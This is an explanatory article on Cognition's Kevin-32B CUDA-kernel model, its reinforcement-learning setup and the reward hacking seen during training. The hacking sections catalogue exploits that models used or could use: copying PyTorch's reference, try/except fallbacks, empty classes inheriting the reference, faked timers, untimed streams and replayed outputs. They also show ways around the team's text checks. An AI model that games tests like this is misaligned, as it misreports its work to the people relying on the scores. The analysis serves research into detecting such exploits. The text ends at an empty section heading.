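# Kevin-32B: Cognition's model for writing CUDA kernels, and its reward hacking

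## The task: replacing PyTorch code with faster GPU kernels

Kevin-32B is an open-weight language model that writes CUDA kernels, the programs that run a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition AI, the company behind the programming agent Devin, released it in early May 2025. A hosting company's listing, Featherless' *Kevin-32B* (2025), gives 6 May as the publication date, and Cognition's announcement on the forum Hacker News, *Show HN* (2025), is dated 7 May. There, the company called Kevin, to its knowledge, the first open-source model trained through reinforcement learning to write kernels. The name is short for "K(ernel D)evin". According to the model card, Cognition's *Kevin-32B*, the model has 32 billion parameters and is a fine-tuned version of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

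The fullest account of the project is *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Three of its five authors did the work as interns at Cognition, and a fourth, Simon Guo, had also co-written the benchmark that supplied the tasks. AI safety researchers have reason to read the paper because models in the project sometimes earned reward without writing the kernels they were supposed to write. The paper includes excerpts of that code and the rules the team added to stop it. Readers need some knowledge of what a legitimate solution looks like to judge those excerpts.

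### Kernels, references and speedups

CUDA, which Nvidia's *CUDA Programming Guide* calls "a parallel computing platform and programming model", lets programmers use Nvidia GPUs for general computing. Nvidia's *Intro to CUDA C++* defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU when a program on the CPU calls it. Many threads run the same kernel in parallel, each typically on its own small piece of the data.

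Most people who build neural networks never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a Python library whose operators, such as matrix multiplication and convolution, call kernels that experts have already tuned. By default, PyTorch runs these operators one at a time, in a mode called PyTorch Eager. Each of Kevin's tasks starts from a short PyTorch program, called the PyTorch reference. The model has to write a faster replacement that gives the same output, with its kernels in CUDA C++ inside a Python file.

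The reference does double duty. Its output is the standard of correctness, and its running time is the baseline for speed:

speedup = running time of the reference ÷ running time of the replacement

If the PyTorch reference takes 2 milliseconds and the new code takes 1, the speedup is 2x. A speedup below 1x means the new code is slower than the reference.

### KernelBench in early 2025

The tasks came from *KernelBench*, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs in three levels that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues presented in February 2025. The last column below gives the highest share of tasks for which any model they tested wrote, in a single attempt, code that was correct and faster than PyTorch Eager.

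| Level | Tasks | Content | Best single-attempt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One operator, such as a matrix multiplication, a convolution or a loss function | 12% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| 2 | 100 | A sequence of operators, such as a convolution, a ReLU and a bias | 36% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| 3 | 50 | A whole model architecture, such as AlexNet or MiniGPT | 12% (OpenAI o1) |

Level 1 is harder than it looks, because PyTorch usually runs a single operator on a kernel that specialists have already optimized. Level 2 leaves more room for improvement because one kernel can do the work of several operators, which is called fusion. Level 3 programs are long, and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model on the other two levels, scored only 2% on them. It often failed because its code was wrong.

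KernelBench has no sample solutions, so its evaluation program checks new code by running it and the reference code on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For each task, it uses five sets of randomly generated tensors (arrays of numbers) of a fixed shape. If the new code passes, the program runs it three times to warm up, then times 100 runs and uses the average to calculate the speedup.

Five inputs cannot prove that two programs always agree, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that no general procedure can. They defend the number with a small trial on 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed all five tests and then all 100 of a longer series. The 19 that produced wrong values failed every test in both series, and the other 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. This is decent evidence that five inputs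 catch ordinary mistakes, but not that they catch code that exploits the testing procedure itself, since extra inputs pass through the same procedure. The Kevin project did find a flaw that code could exploit in this way.

The original KernelBench prompt also let a model decide how much of the program to rewrite. It gave the model "complete freedom to choose the set of operators you want to replace" and explicitly allowed a mix of custom kernels and unchanged PyTorch. A program that rewrote a fast ReLU and left a slow convolution to PyTorch was therefore a legitimate answer.

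Kevin's prompt is stricter. It tells the model to replace the PyTorch operators with raw CUDA kernels, and it bans torch.nn, the part of PyTorch that holds the ready-made layers, except for parameters, containers and initialization. A program that replaces only some of the operators now breaks the rules, so some of what Baronio and colleagues report as reward hacking is hacking only under their narrower task. A program with no custom kernel evades the point of the benchmark under either prompt. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark, puts this first in a list of common hacks: the code calls PyTorch or an Nvidia library and passes the correctness check, but contains no real CUDA.

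### Why the task attracted reinforcement learning

Language models learn most programming languages from the huge amount of code that people have published, but little of that code is CUDA. Ouyang and colleagues put CUDA's share of The Stack, a popular collection of open-source code, at 0.073%, while Baronio and colleagues put it below 0.01%. Either way, models have few examples to learn from, and few programmers can write more at a high standard. FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of Transformer models, appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer itself, and the version for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs came two years after those GPUs were released.

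One way around the shortage is to leave the model unchanged and use more computing power on each problem, by having software agents generate and test many candidate kernels. Baronio and colleagues cite a cost of about $15 per kernel for one such system, and they argue that the underlying model's ability limits all such systems.

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead. The model produces many answers to a task, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This doesn't require expert solutions. Kernel writing is unusually easy to score automatically because a computer can compile the code, compare its output with the reference and time it. The reward can also be finer-grained than the pass or fail of an ordinary software test, because a correct kernel can nearly always be made a bit faster. Kevin's reward combines a fixed bonus for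 correctness with the measured speedup.

There was also evidence that models could use test results to improve their code. When Ouyang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 ten rounds on each Level 2 task, with error messages and timing profiles after every round, the share of tasks on which it beat PyTorch rose from 36% to 72%. Human performance engineers work similarly, and the Kevin project set out to make this cycle of testing and revision part of training.

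Training with automatic scoring reinforces whatever the scoring program rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in an unintended way, without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. In February 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) had already reported that some CUDA kernels from an AI system built by Sakana AI were bogus. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

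### What fusion saves

The worked example in the Kevin paper is a 3D convolution followed by tanh, clamp and GELU. The convolution slides a small block of weights, called the filter, through a volume of numbers and adds up the products at each position. Tanh then squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1, clamp cuts off values beyond set limits, and GELU applies a smooth activation function. Nearly all the arithmetic is in the convolution, but the other three steps still take surprisingly long to run because of memory access.

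A GPU has a large, slow main memory and a small amount of fast memory close to its computing units. Nvidia's A100 can perform nearly 20 trillion operations in the time it takes to load about 400 billion numbers from main memory, according to Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022). A function that processes each number separately, such as tanh, has to load every value and store the result, so it spends more time on memory access than on arithmetic unless it performs about a hundred or more operations per number.

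Horace He's simplest example is the cosine of a cosine. Running the two cosines as separate operators takes two reads and two writes per number. A fused kernel reads each number once, applies both cosines while the value is still in fast memory, and writes once, which halves the time. PyTorch Eager cannot fuse the operators because it runs each one before it receives the next.

The same counting method applies to the convolution task. In the reference code, the convolution writes its full output to main memory, then tanh, clamp and GELU each read that tensor and write it back, for a total of seven passes over the data. A fused kernel can apply all three operations to each value before storing it, so it needs only one pass.

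Kevin's reported speedups are all measured against Eager mode, which is a fairly easy baseline to beat here. PyTorch also has a compiler, torch.compile, that performs many fusions automatically, so part of a Level 2 speedup over Eager may be available to any PyTorch user without a custom kernel. The effect varies by model. In KernelBench's single-attempt results, o1's success rate on Level 2 fell from 24% to 19% when the compiler replaced Eager as the baseline, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 7% to 2%, but DeepSeek-R1's stayed almost unchanged at 37%.

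### One kernel in eight turns

Baronio and colleagues follow Kevin through eight turns on the convolution task, which it was not trained on. In each turn, Kevin makes one attempt at the kernel, given any earlier attempts and their test results.

The first attempt was already a fused kernel. Each thread computes one output value. It loops over the input channels and the three dimensions of the filter, adds up the products, applies tanh, clamp and GELU to the sum, and stores the result. Because ready-made layers are banned, the code also has to create the convolution's weights using PyTorch's default recipe, which the exceptions for parameters and initialization allow. The kernel was correct, with a speedup of 1.06x. The paper does not explain why the gain was so small. A likely reason is that Kevin had replaced a heavily tuned library convolution with plain nested loops, and the slower arithmetic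 offset most of the time saved on memory traffic.

Turn 2 ended in a compilation error. In turn 3, Kevin rearranged the loops to improve coalesced access, in which neighboring threads read neighboring memory addresses. This is the fastest way for a GPU to read memory because the hardware can serve those reads together. But the speedup dropped to 0.61x, well below the PyTorch baseline. In turn 4, Kevin tried the same strategy with a different loop order and reached 1.19x. It would have missed this improvement if it had dropped any idea that made the kernel slower. In turns 5 and 6, Kevin calculated some indices in advance and removed intermediate variables, with no measurable effect.

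The big gain came in turn 7, when a change that the authors call surprising raised the speedup to 1.93x. In the first version, the convolution's "kernel size" (the width of its filter, unrelated to GPU kernels) was an ordinary variable, so the compiler could not determine how many times the three innermost loops would run. In turn 7, the Python code inserts this number into the CUDA source before compilation. The compiler can then unroll the loops, which means writing out every repetition as a straight sequence of instructions, with no counter to update and no test for the end of the loop.

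The paper attributes the speedup to unrolling, which is plausible, but the printed code also differs from the first version in other ways. For example, it simplifies the address calculations and turns on a compiler option called fast math, which trades some numerical accuracy for speed. The authors do not time these changes separately, so the exact contribution of unrolling is unknown.

On its last turn, Kevin tried a more ambitious approach, dividing the computation more finely and combining the partial results with a warp-level reduction, in which the 32 threads of a group called a warp combine their values directly. The reduction ran along the wrong axis, so the output was incorrect, although Cognition reports that Kevin got complex reductions of this kind right on several other tasks. The mistake did not hurt Kevin's result here, because the evaluation scores a series of turns by its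 fastest correct kernel, which came from turn 7.

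## From single attempts to repeated refinement: how Kevin was trained

Training has to score every kernel, including failures, and use those scores to update the model's weights, whereas an evaluation can keep just the fastest correct kernel from a series of turns. Baronio and colleagues first trained with single attempts, then moved to series of four attempts after the single-attempt run stalled.

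### The kernel score

Each kernel earns a score S:

S = 0.3·[correct] + (T_baseline ÷ T_kernel)·[correct]

The term [correct] is 1 if the kernel's output matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio T_baseline ÷ T_kernel is the speedup over PyTorch. A wrong kernel scores 0 at any speed. A correct one scores 0.8 if it runs at half PyTorch's speed, 1.3 if it matches PyTorch and 2.3 if it is twice as fast.

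The 0.3 bonus for correctness affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the model can write either a safe kernel that matches PyTorch's speed or a risky one that would be twice as fast but might be wrong. The risky kernel gets a higher average reward if it works at least 57% of the time (1.3 ÷ 2.3). Raising the bonus to 1 would raise that threshold to 67%, and removing it would lower the threshold to 50%.

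The team tried both alternatives in small single-turn runs on QwQ-32B. With a weight of 1, the reward leveled off and then fell, and the model focused on correct kernels without exploring faster ones. With a weight of 0, the reward also leveled off. The team concluded that correctness should earn a small reward of its own. There is little evidence for exactly 0.3, since the main single-turn run used that weight and also reached a plateau.

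Later work offers some indirect support. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a correctness weight of 1 to train models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a higher-level language than CUDA. In an early version of their training, the share of kernels at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. This resembles the over-cautious behavior in the Kevin trial, but they fixed it without lowering the weight. They added a reward for kernels that account for much of the program's GPU time and filtered out training samples whose kernels don't. Unlike Kevin's formula, theirs also capped the speedup term, at 3, so that an abnormal timing could not produce a huge reward.

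Two other changes to the reward made training worse. The first gave partial credit for code that compiled or ran, and the model over-optimized for those intermediate steps, producing, for example, kernels that compiled but gave wrong output. The second penalized long answers. The team tried it on a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which stopped writing out any reasoning within 10 training steps, and its reward collapsed.

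### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A score of 1.3 means little without a comparison. It is excellent on a task where most attempts fail and poor on one where most attempts double PyTorch's speed. Kevin's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the comparison within each task:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same task.
2. The evaluation program scores each answer.
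3. The training program converts each score r into an advantage, A = (r − mean) ÷ std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group.
4. An update to the weights makes the tokens (word fragments) of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If four answers score 0, 0, 1.3 and 2.3, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so the advantages are −0.93, −0.93, 0.41 and 1.45. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually trains a second neural network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

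Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage independent of speed when only one kernel in a group works. If 15 of 16 kernels fail, the working kernel's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, whether it is ten times slower than PyTorch or ten times faster. When success is rare, any program that passes the tests therefore gets strong reinforcement, which contributed to the smaller models' reward hacking.

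If all 16 kernels fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. The starting model therefore has to succeed sometimes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was too weak to learn, which is one reason the team switched to QwQ-32B. The tasks also need a range of difficulty. When the team trained the 14-billion-parameter model on easy tasks alone, its reward soon stopped rising. Kevin's training set had 180 tasks, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench.

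GRPO also limits the size of each change. The team made two updates per batch of answers, so by the second update the model differed slightly from the version that wrote them. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio rises above 1.28 for a token in a good answer, or drops below 0.8 for one in a bad answer, pushing it further brings no benefit.

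Standard GRPO also has a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Kevin's team set it to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for doing so. The penalty is useful when another neural network does the scoring, because that network is reliable only on text similar to its own training data, but a rule-based checker doesn't have this limitation. The argument is weaker for kernels than for mathematics problems with known answers, because a kernel test can have gaps, and without the penalty nothing in the update discourages the model from drifting toward them.

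### The single-turn plateau

In the single-turn run, the model wrote 16 answers per task, each up to 16,384 tokens, and never saw the test results. The team trained it for 50 steps, or 100 weight updates, by which point the reward had stopped rising.

Baronio and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. Many kernels were nearly correct, often one syntax or compilation fix away from working, but still scored 0. In a group with even one working kernel, a score of 0 is below average, so training made these near misses less likely. The correct kernels were also not very fast, because a risky optimization that failed would lose the whole score.

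To address the first problem, the training let the model see the error and try again, then passed some of the reward for the repaired kernel back to the previous attempt. The compilation trial had shown the risk of giving partial credit instead.

### Training on four turns

In the final run, each training step covered 8 tasks. The model produced 16 separate trajectories for each task, and each trajectory had four turns. That makes 64 kernels per task and 512 per step.

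After every turn, the evaluation program reports one of five results: the answer broke the required format, failed to compile, crashed, gave wrong output, or was correct. The report includes an error message for any of the four failures, or the speedup and a note that the code can be made faster if the answer was correct. The prompt for the next turn contains the original task, the earlier kernels and their results in chronological order, and an instruction to "restart your reasoning process and generate new, complete code." If the history is too long for the model's context window, the oldest turns drop out first.

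The model's reasoning would fill that window quickly. QwQ-32B writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and on kernel tasks the accumulated reasoning reached 50,000 to 100,000 tokens within a few turns. The team therefore replaced the reasoning from earlier turns with short summaries of the model's changes, which the model writes at the end of each answer. The reward for each turn also applies to its summary, so training favors summaries that lead to better kernels later. No part of the reward depends on whether the summary faithfully describes the discarded reasoning.

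Kevin's team split each trajectory into four training examples, where a simple implementation would treat it as one. Each example consists of one turn's reasoning, kernel and summary, with the earlier history as its prompt. Each gets its own reward, so a poor second attempt can get a different reward from a good third one.

A full training run took several days, a lot of computing time for a small project. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Silas Alberti, one of the paper's authors, puts the resources at a few interns and 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. In the setup the paper describes, eight GPUs each handled one task. Each GPU generated kernels, moved the software that runs the language model into the CPU's memory to make room for testing and timing the kernels, then loaded it back for the next turn. The tests ran in a sandbox so that a kernel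 with an illegal memory access could not crash the whole run.

### Sharing credit between turns

A slow or broken kernel can be a useful step toward a fast one, as turn 3 of the convolution example suggests. The reward for a turn should reflect this, and the team considered several ways to do this.

The greedy option gives each turn only its own score, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it leads straight to a fast kernel. Another option is to reward only the last kernel, but the last attempt is often a risky one that fails, as in the convolution example. Giving every turn the best score in the trajectory avoids that problem but rewards useful and useless turns equally. Turns after the best kernel could not have contributed to it, but discarding them would waste data that took a lot of compute to generate.

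Kevin's reward for turn t is a discounted sum of its own score and all later scores in the trajectory:

R_t = Σ γ^(i−t) r_i, for i = t, …, T

Here r_i is the kernel score at turn i, T is the last turn, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor. Kevin used γ = 0.4, so each turn's reward is its own score plus 40% of the next turn's score, 16% of the one after that, 6.4% of the one three turns later, and so on. The main alternative replaces the sum with a maximum, so the reward is the largest of these discounted scores.

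Take a trajectory in which the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct at half PyTorch's speed, the third is wrong again and the fourth is twice as fast as PyTorch:

| Turn | Kernel score | Reward with the sum | Reward with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.168 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under the sum, turn 1 receives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from turn 2 and 0.064 × 2.3 ≈ 0.147 from turn 4. Under the maximum, it receives only the 0.32. Turn 2 earns 0.8 for its own kernel, to which the sum adds 0.368 from turn 4 and the maximum adds nothing. The sum therefore favors trajectories with several good kernels, while the maximum favors a single very good one.

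Under both rules, turn 3 gets 0.92 for a kernel that did not work. Its error message may have led to the fast kernel in turn 4, or turn 4 may have started afresh. Turn 3 gets the same credit either way, because the formula assigns credit by position alone. Training relies on comparison with many other trajectories to average out such mistakes.

The discount also matters. With γ = 0.8, the failed third turn would earn 1.84, which is most of what the successful fourth turn earns. The team trained four models, using the sum and the maximum with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, then tested each on 16 trajectories of eight turns. The sum with γ = 0.4 did worse on the first turn but improved most over later turns, and it was the best of the four over all eight. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns.

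*Dr. Kernel*, a later paper by Liu, Xu and colleagues, isolates the effect of passing credit backward more cleanly. It compares versions of one 8-billion-parameter model that differ in a single setting from a baseline trained with up to three turns and γ = 1. Setting γ to 0, so that each turn earned only its own score, made first attempts substantially worse. Training on single turns also gave worse first attempts than training on several. Kevin's single-turn counterpart, by contrast, was slightly better than Kevin when allowed only one attempt. This may be because Kevin's smaller discount factor gives first attempts less credit for later success, but the two projects also differ in their models, programming languages and data.

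The same experiments raise a problem with GRPO. An answer's own score is part of the group average that the method subtracts, so a rare success partly cancels its own reward. For a group of N independent answers, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 1/N, a reduction of about 6% for a group of 16. A constant reduction would act like a slightly lower learning rate, but the reduction varies if some trajectories end early and leave smaller groups. Liu and colleagues got better results by leaving each answer out of its own average. Their GRPO version stopped improving after roughly 200 steps. Kevin's final run was far shorter, so the problem may not have held it back much.

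Kevin's training also compares all 64 kernels for a task with one another, regardless of turn, whereas *Dr. Kernel* compares first attempts with first attempts, second with second, and so on. Suppose all four kernels in every trajectory score 1.3. Under Kevin's sum, the first turn gets a reward of 2.11 and the last only 1.3, because no later turns add to it. The last kernel would then count as below average despite being just as good. Later kernels tend to be better than earlier ones, which partly offsets this disadvantage.

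With the sum and γ = 0.4, Kevin's reward rose steadily instead of leveling off. Answers first became shorter, then longer again as the model attempted more sophisticated kernels, and at step 30 the team raised the length limit from about 16,000 to 22,000 tokens. A multi-turn step produces four times as many kernels per task as a single-turn step, so the extra data might explain some of the improvement. The team's other trials offer only modest support for this explanation, since raising the number of trajectories from 16 to 64 slightly improved correctness but did not significantly improve overall performance.

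### "Okay Amigos": the signs of collapse

With longer training, the model eventually began to produce repetitive, nonsensical text, which the team called junk. The junk appeared first in the last turn of a trajectory, where the prompt is longest, then spread to earlier turns until the model collapsed.

QwQ-32B always starts its reasoning with "Okay," followed by a sentence about the problem. After 40 steps of multi-turn training, some answers began instead with phrases such as "Okay Amigos, so I need to optimize" or "Okay Holy crap". The team named the share of answers that departed from the usual opening the "Not Okay Ratio". Its rise was an early sign of trouble, starting around step 48, about 15 steps before the model began producing junk.

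This warning sign is easy to check, since a program only has to read the first few characters of each answer. It works because the original model opened its answers so consistently that any departure stands out. A model with more varied openings would need some other marker, and the paper does not test whether the ratio predicts collapse in models other than QwQ.

The team first tried to stop the drift by restoring the KL penalty, at strengths of 0.001 and 0.01. This slowed learning without making the model more stable. Two other changes together delayed the junk until about step 100.

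One was constant length normalization, which the team took from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues showed that this pushes the model toward longer wrong answers over time, because each token in a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 2,000. Dividing by the same constant for every answer removes that bias. Repetitive junk tends to run on until it hits the length limit, so the standard formula penalizes it too lightly.

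The other change was gradient clipping at 0.05. The gradient is the list of adjustments that an update would make to the model's weights, before scaling by the learning rate. If its overall size exceeds 0.05, the training program shrinks it to that size so no single batch can move the model far. Baronio and colleagues report the combined benefit of the two changes, so their separate contributions are unclear.

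They also do not establish why the model became unstable. They note that QwQ-32B had already been through heavy training after pretraining, and that more reinforcement learning can easily destabilize such a model. *Dr. Kernel* suggests another possible cause. Projects like these use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. When Liu and colleagues discarded answers for which these probabilities differed too much, their training became more stable. Kevin was also trained with separate programs, vLLM for generation and DeepSpeed for updates, so the same mismatch could have contributed.

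The final run lasted 40 steps, or 80 weight updates, and ended before the Not Okay Ratio would have started to climb. The team says it stopped there because of limited compute and long training times. At 8 tasks per step, the model saw each of the 180 training tasks fewer than two times on average. The reward was still rising, so the method could probably produce a better model than Kevin. The same constraints kept the team from comparing training settings more fully. It chose four turns for efficiency and never tested whether training with two or eight would have produced a better model.

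## Reward hacking during the project, and the checks against it

Cognition's team saw reward hacking at two points in the project. In early experiments, small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often submitted PyTorch's own implementation instead of a kernel. Later, stronger models wrote working kernels for the easy parts of a task and left the hard part to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues call both behaviors reward hacking, though the label fits the first much better. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common either behavior was.

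### Three ways to submit PyTorch's own code

The printed examples from the early runs all concern ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest one creates PyTorch's built-in ReLU layer and applies it to the input. This is the same code as the reference, so its output is correct and its speedup is about 1.0x.

A second example does contain a CUDA kernel, but the kernel is broken and sits inside a Python try statement. When it fails, the except branch runs PyTorch's ReLU instead. This defeats the scoring, because a kernel that doesn't compile gets 1.3 when it should get 0. Programmers often write fallbacks like this, and the code openly prints a message that the custom kernel failed and the default ReLU is taking over. The fallback runs only when the kernel raises an error, so a kernel that runs but returns wrong numbers doesn't trigger it.

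In the third example, the file defines a class with a CUDA implementation, then a second class with the same name. The second class inherits everything from the reference program and adds nothing, since its body is only "pass". Python keeps the later definition, so the evaluation program runs the reference instead of the CUDA code.

### Why copies spread

A copy of the reference scores 1.3 under Kevin's formula, while a genuine kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8. GRPO makes this gap matter more because it compares answers within each group. The table gives the advantages in three possible groups of 16 answers, calculated with the population standard deviation.

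| Group | Copy | Honest kernel at 0.5x | Failed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 15 failures | 3.87 | none in group | −0.26 |
| 1 copy, 1 honest kernel, 14 failures | 3.26 | 1.87 | −0.37 |
| 12 copies, 1 honest kernel, 3 failures | 0.54 | −0.44 | −2.02 |

Without the copy, the honest kernel in the second group would be the only success and would have an advantage of 3.87. The copy cuts that by half. Once copies dominate the group, the honest kernel scores below average, and training makes it less likely. If all 16 answers are copies, their scores differ only by timing noise, and the model can learn nothing useful from the task. This fits what the team saw with the 7-billion-parameter model, which hacked its reward and failed to learn.

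Copying the PyTorch reference is also less risky than writing a real kernel. A real kernel that works half the time has to run 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch to match a copy's average reward, and a weak model will almost never write one that fast.

### Fusing the cheap operators

On Level 2 tasks, the stronger models hacked the reward by fusing simple operators, such as ReLU and max, and leaving expensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues object that the expensive operators were the ones worth optimizing.

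Whether this counts as cheating depends on the instructions. Kevin's published prompt forbids it, unlike KernelBench's original prompt and the one in *MaxCode* (2026), a later project on automated code optimization. But the team added stricter format checks in response to this behavior, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the prompt already banned torch.nn layers then. If it didn't, the models were following their instructions.

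Partial fusion can also be a good choice for an engineer who only wants a faster program. In the convolution task that Kevin worked through over eight turns, the reference makes seven passes over the output data. A program that kept PyTorch's tuned convolution and fused the other three operations would need only three passes, because the convolution would write the data once and the fused kernel would read it once and write it once. Kevin's first attempt replaced the PyTorch convolution for a gain of just 6%.

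Liu and colleagues use the term "lazy optimization" for kernels that don't achieve a meaningful speedup, and they treat it as a separate problem from reward hacking. That category seems to fit a partly fused program better, because such a program, unlike a copied ReLU, contains a real kernel, though one that does less of the work than the team wanted. Cognition still had a good reason to forbid such programs, because a model that always leaves convolutions to PyTorch never learns to write kernels for them.

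### Does hacking come from weakness?

Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model. If a model can't write correct kernels, hacked kernels are likely to be the only ones that earn a positive reward. So their first remedy was to use a stronger base model, QwQ-32B.

The arithmetic supports them on copying. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are genuine kernels at 1.5x, each scoring 1.8, and the last is a copy. The copy's advantage is now −3.87, so training discourages it as strongly as it encouraged the lone copy among 15 failures. A model that regularly beats PyTorch should therefore stop copying even without a rule against it.

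The project didn't test this directly, because the team also tightened its checks and the paper reports no run in which QwQ-32B trained without the tighter checks. The partial fusions show that stronger models still took shortcuts of a different kind.

Later work gives more reason to doubt that using a more capable model prevents reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of hack from the training of a far more capable model. One is calling the baseline operator. In the others, the program contains a custom kernel that contributes nothing: the code never calls it, ignores its result, puts it in a branch that never runs, uses it to pass along an output unchanged, or combines the output with values that have no effect. These hacks are more elaborate than the 7-billion-parameter model's copies, but they too avoid the work of writing a useful kernel.

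The exploits in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against hardware limits, took more skill. Its checks rejected 589 submissions by AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 259 kernels, was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 134 replaced functions such as the one that reports elapsed time, so that the program appeared to run faster than it did. A hundred moved work onto a separate CUDA stream (a queue of GPU operations) that the timer didn't measure, and 67 saved the correct output during the correctness check and replayed it during timing.

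*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports similar behavior on GSO, a set of realistic code-optimization tasks, where frontier models exploited the evaluation even though the tasks were not impossible. The tasks were still hard, so the capability explanation may still hold, with stronger models reaching their limits on harder tasks. But that makes the explanation less useful, because people will keep giving stronger models harder tasks.

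Hacks also differ in how much they can raise the score. A copy can never score much above 1.3, so a capable model can do better by writing a fast kernel. A false timing has no such limit. A kernel that appeared to run 100 times as fast as PyTorch would score 100.3, far more than almost any correctly timed kernel. A more capable model would still have an incentive to fake the timing, and would find the exploit more easily.

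### What the format checks could catch

The team's other remedy was a set of rules that give an answer zero reward if it contains forbidden text. Each rule answers one of the observed hacks:

- PyTorch's neural-network operators, against copies and partial fusions
- "try" or "except", against fallbacks
- "pass", against empty classes that inherit from the reference

According to the paper's appendix, the first rule rejects any code that contains "torch.nn" or "torch.nn.functional". The real check must have been more selective, because a literal text search would have given a score of zero to both Kevin's showcased convolution kernel and the sample answer in Kevin's prompt. The kernel uses torch.nn.Module (the standard base class for a PyTorch program), torch.nn.Parameter and torch.nn.init, and the sample answer imports torch.nn. The check presumably allowed the exceptions listed in the prompt,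 plus the base class, but the paper doesn't show the actual check.

The "pass" rule could reject a good kernel because of a comment if the check searches for the word anywhere in the answer. The reference for the convolution task has a comment that begins "Forward pass of the model", which a model could easily repeat.

A text rule that searches for "torch.nn" would also miss the many PyTorch operators outside that module, such as torch.matmul for matrix multiplication. The paper's main text describes a broader ban on "any PyTorch functional operators", which might cover these, depending on how the team implemented it. An answer could also call PyTorch's operators from C++, because Kevin's kernels load a PyTorch header that gives C++ code access to ATen, the library of operators underneath PyTorch. The kernels need parts of ATen for legitimate jobs such as allocating memory, so a check can't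 ban the header outright. *The FM Agent* (2025), a later project that also used KernelBench tasks, checked that its kernels didn't depend on ATen except in the code that launches them.

The inheritance rule is the easiest to get around. A class can inherit from the reference without using the word "pass" if its body is a docstring or any harmless assignment. Nothing in the paper suggests that a model found this workaround, but a model samples thousands of answers during reinforcement learning, and a variant that gets past the check once is reinforced.

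Still, the ban on PyTorch operators was well aimed. In the hacks from the GPT-5 project, something other than the custom kernel produces the output, usually the baseline operator. If a check could reliably block every such operator, most of those programs could not produce the right answer. Liu and colleagues added a run-time check. One of their examples includes a layer normalization kernel that the program never executes. A profiler (a tool that records what runs on the GPU) can reveal this even when the source code looks fine.

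### Faults in the benchmark

Some of the loopholes were in KernelBench itself. The most serious involved data left in GPU memory. For each test, the evaluation program ran the PyTorch reference and then immediately ran the new kernel. The reference wrote the correct answer to a block of memory, and the new kernel could receive the same block for its output. If the kernel filled in only part of the block, the rest still held the reference's answer, and the comparison found no error.

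Extra test inputs couldn't expose this, because the reference left a fresh correct answer in memory each time. A kernel could also benefit from the fault by accident. If an ordinary bug made it skip the last few rows, it would still pass, and would look faster for having skipped them. The loophole depended on how the kernel allocated its output. The sample answer in Kevin's prompt uses a function that fills the memory with zeros, which erases the old answer. Kevin's showcased kernel uses a function that leaves the memory as it is. This is sensible for speed when the kernel writes every value, but it also made the loophole possible.

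The team fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference, so the reference's answer doesn't exist yet when the kernel runs. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often models benefited from the old order.

The other fault affected timing. Starting a kernel takes a small, roughly fixed amount of time, called launch overhead. Many KernelBench inputs were so small that this overhead took up a large part of the measured time. Suppose the overhead is 10 microseconds and a new kernel cuts the computation from 4 microseconds to 2. The measured speedup is 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17x, even though the computation is twice as fast. A reward based on such timings is a poor measure of the kernel's quality, so the team enlarged the tensors in the affected tasks.

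### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

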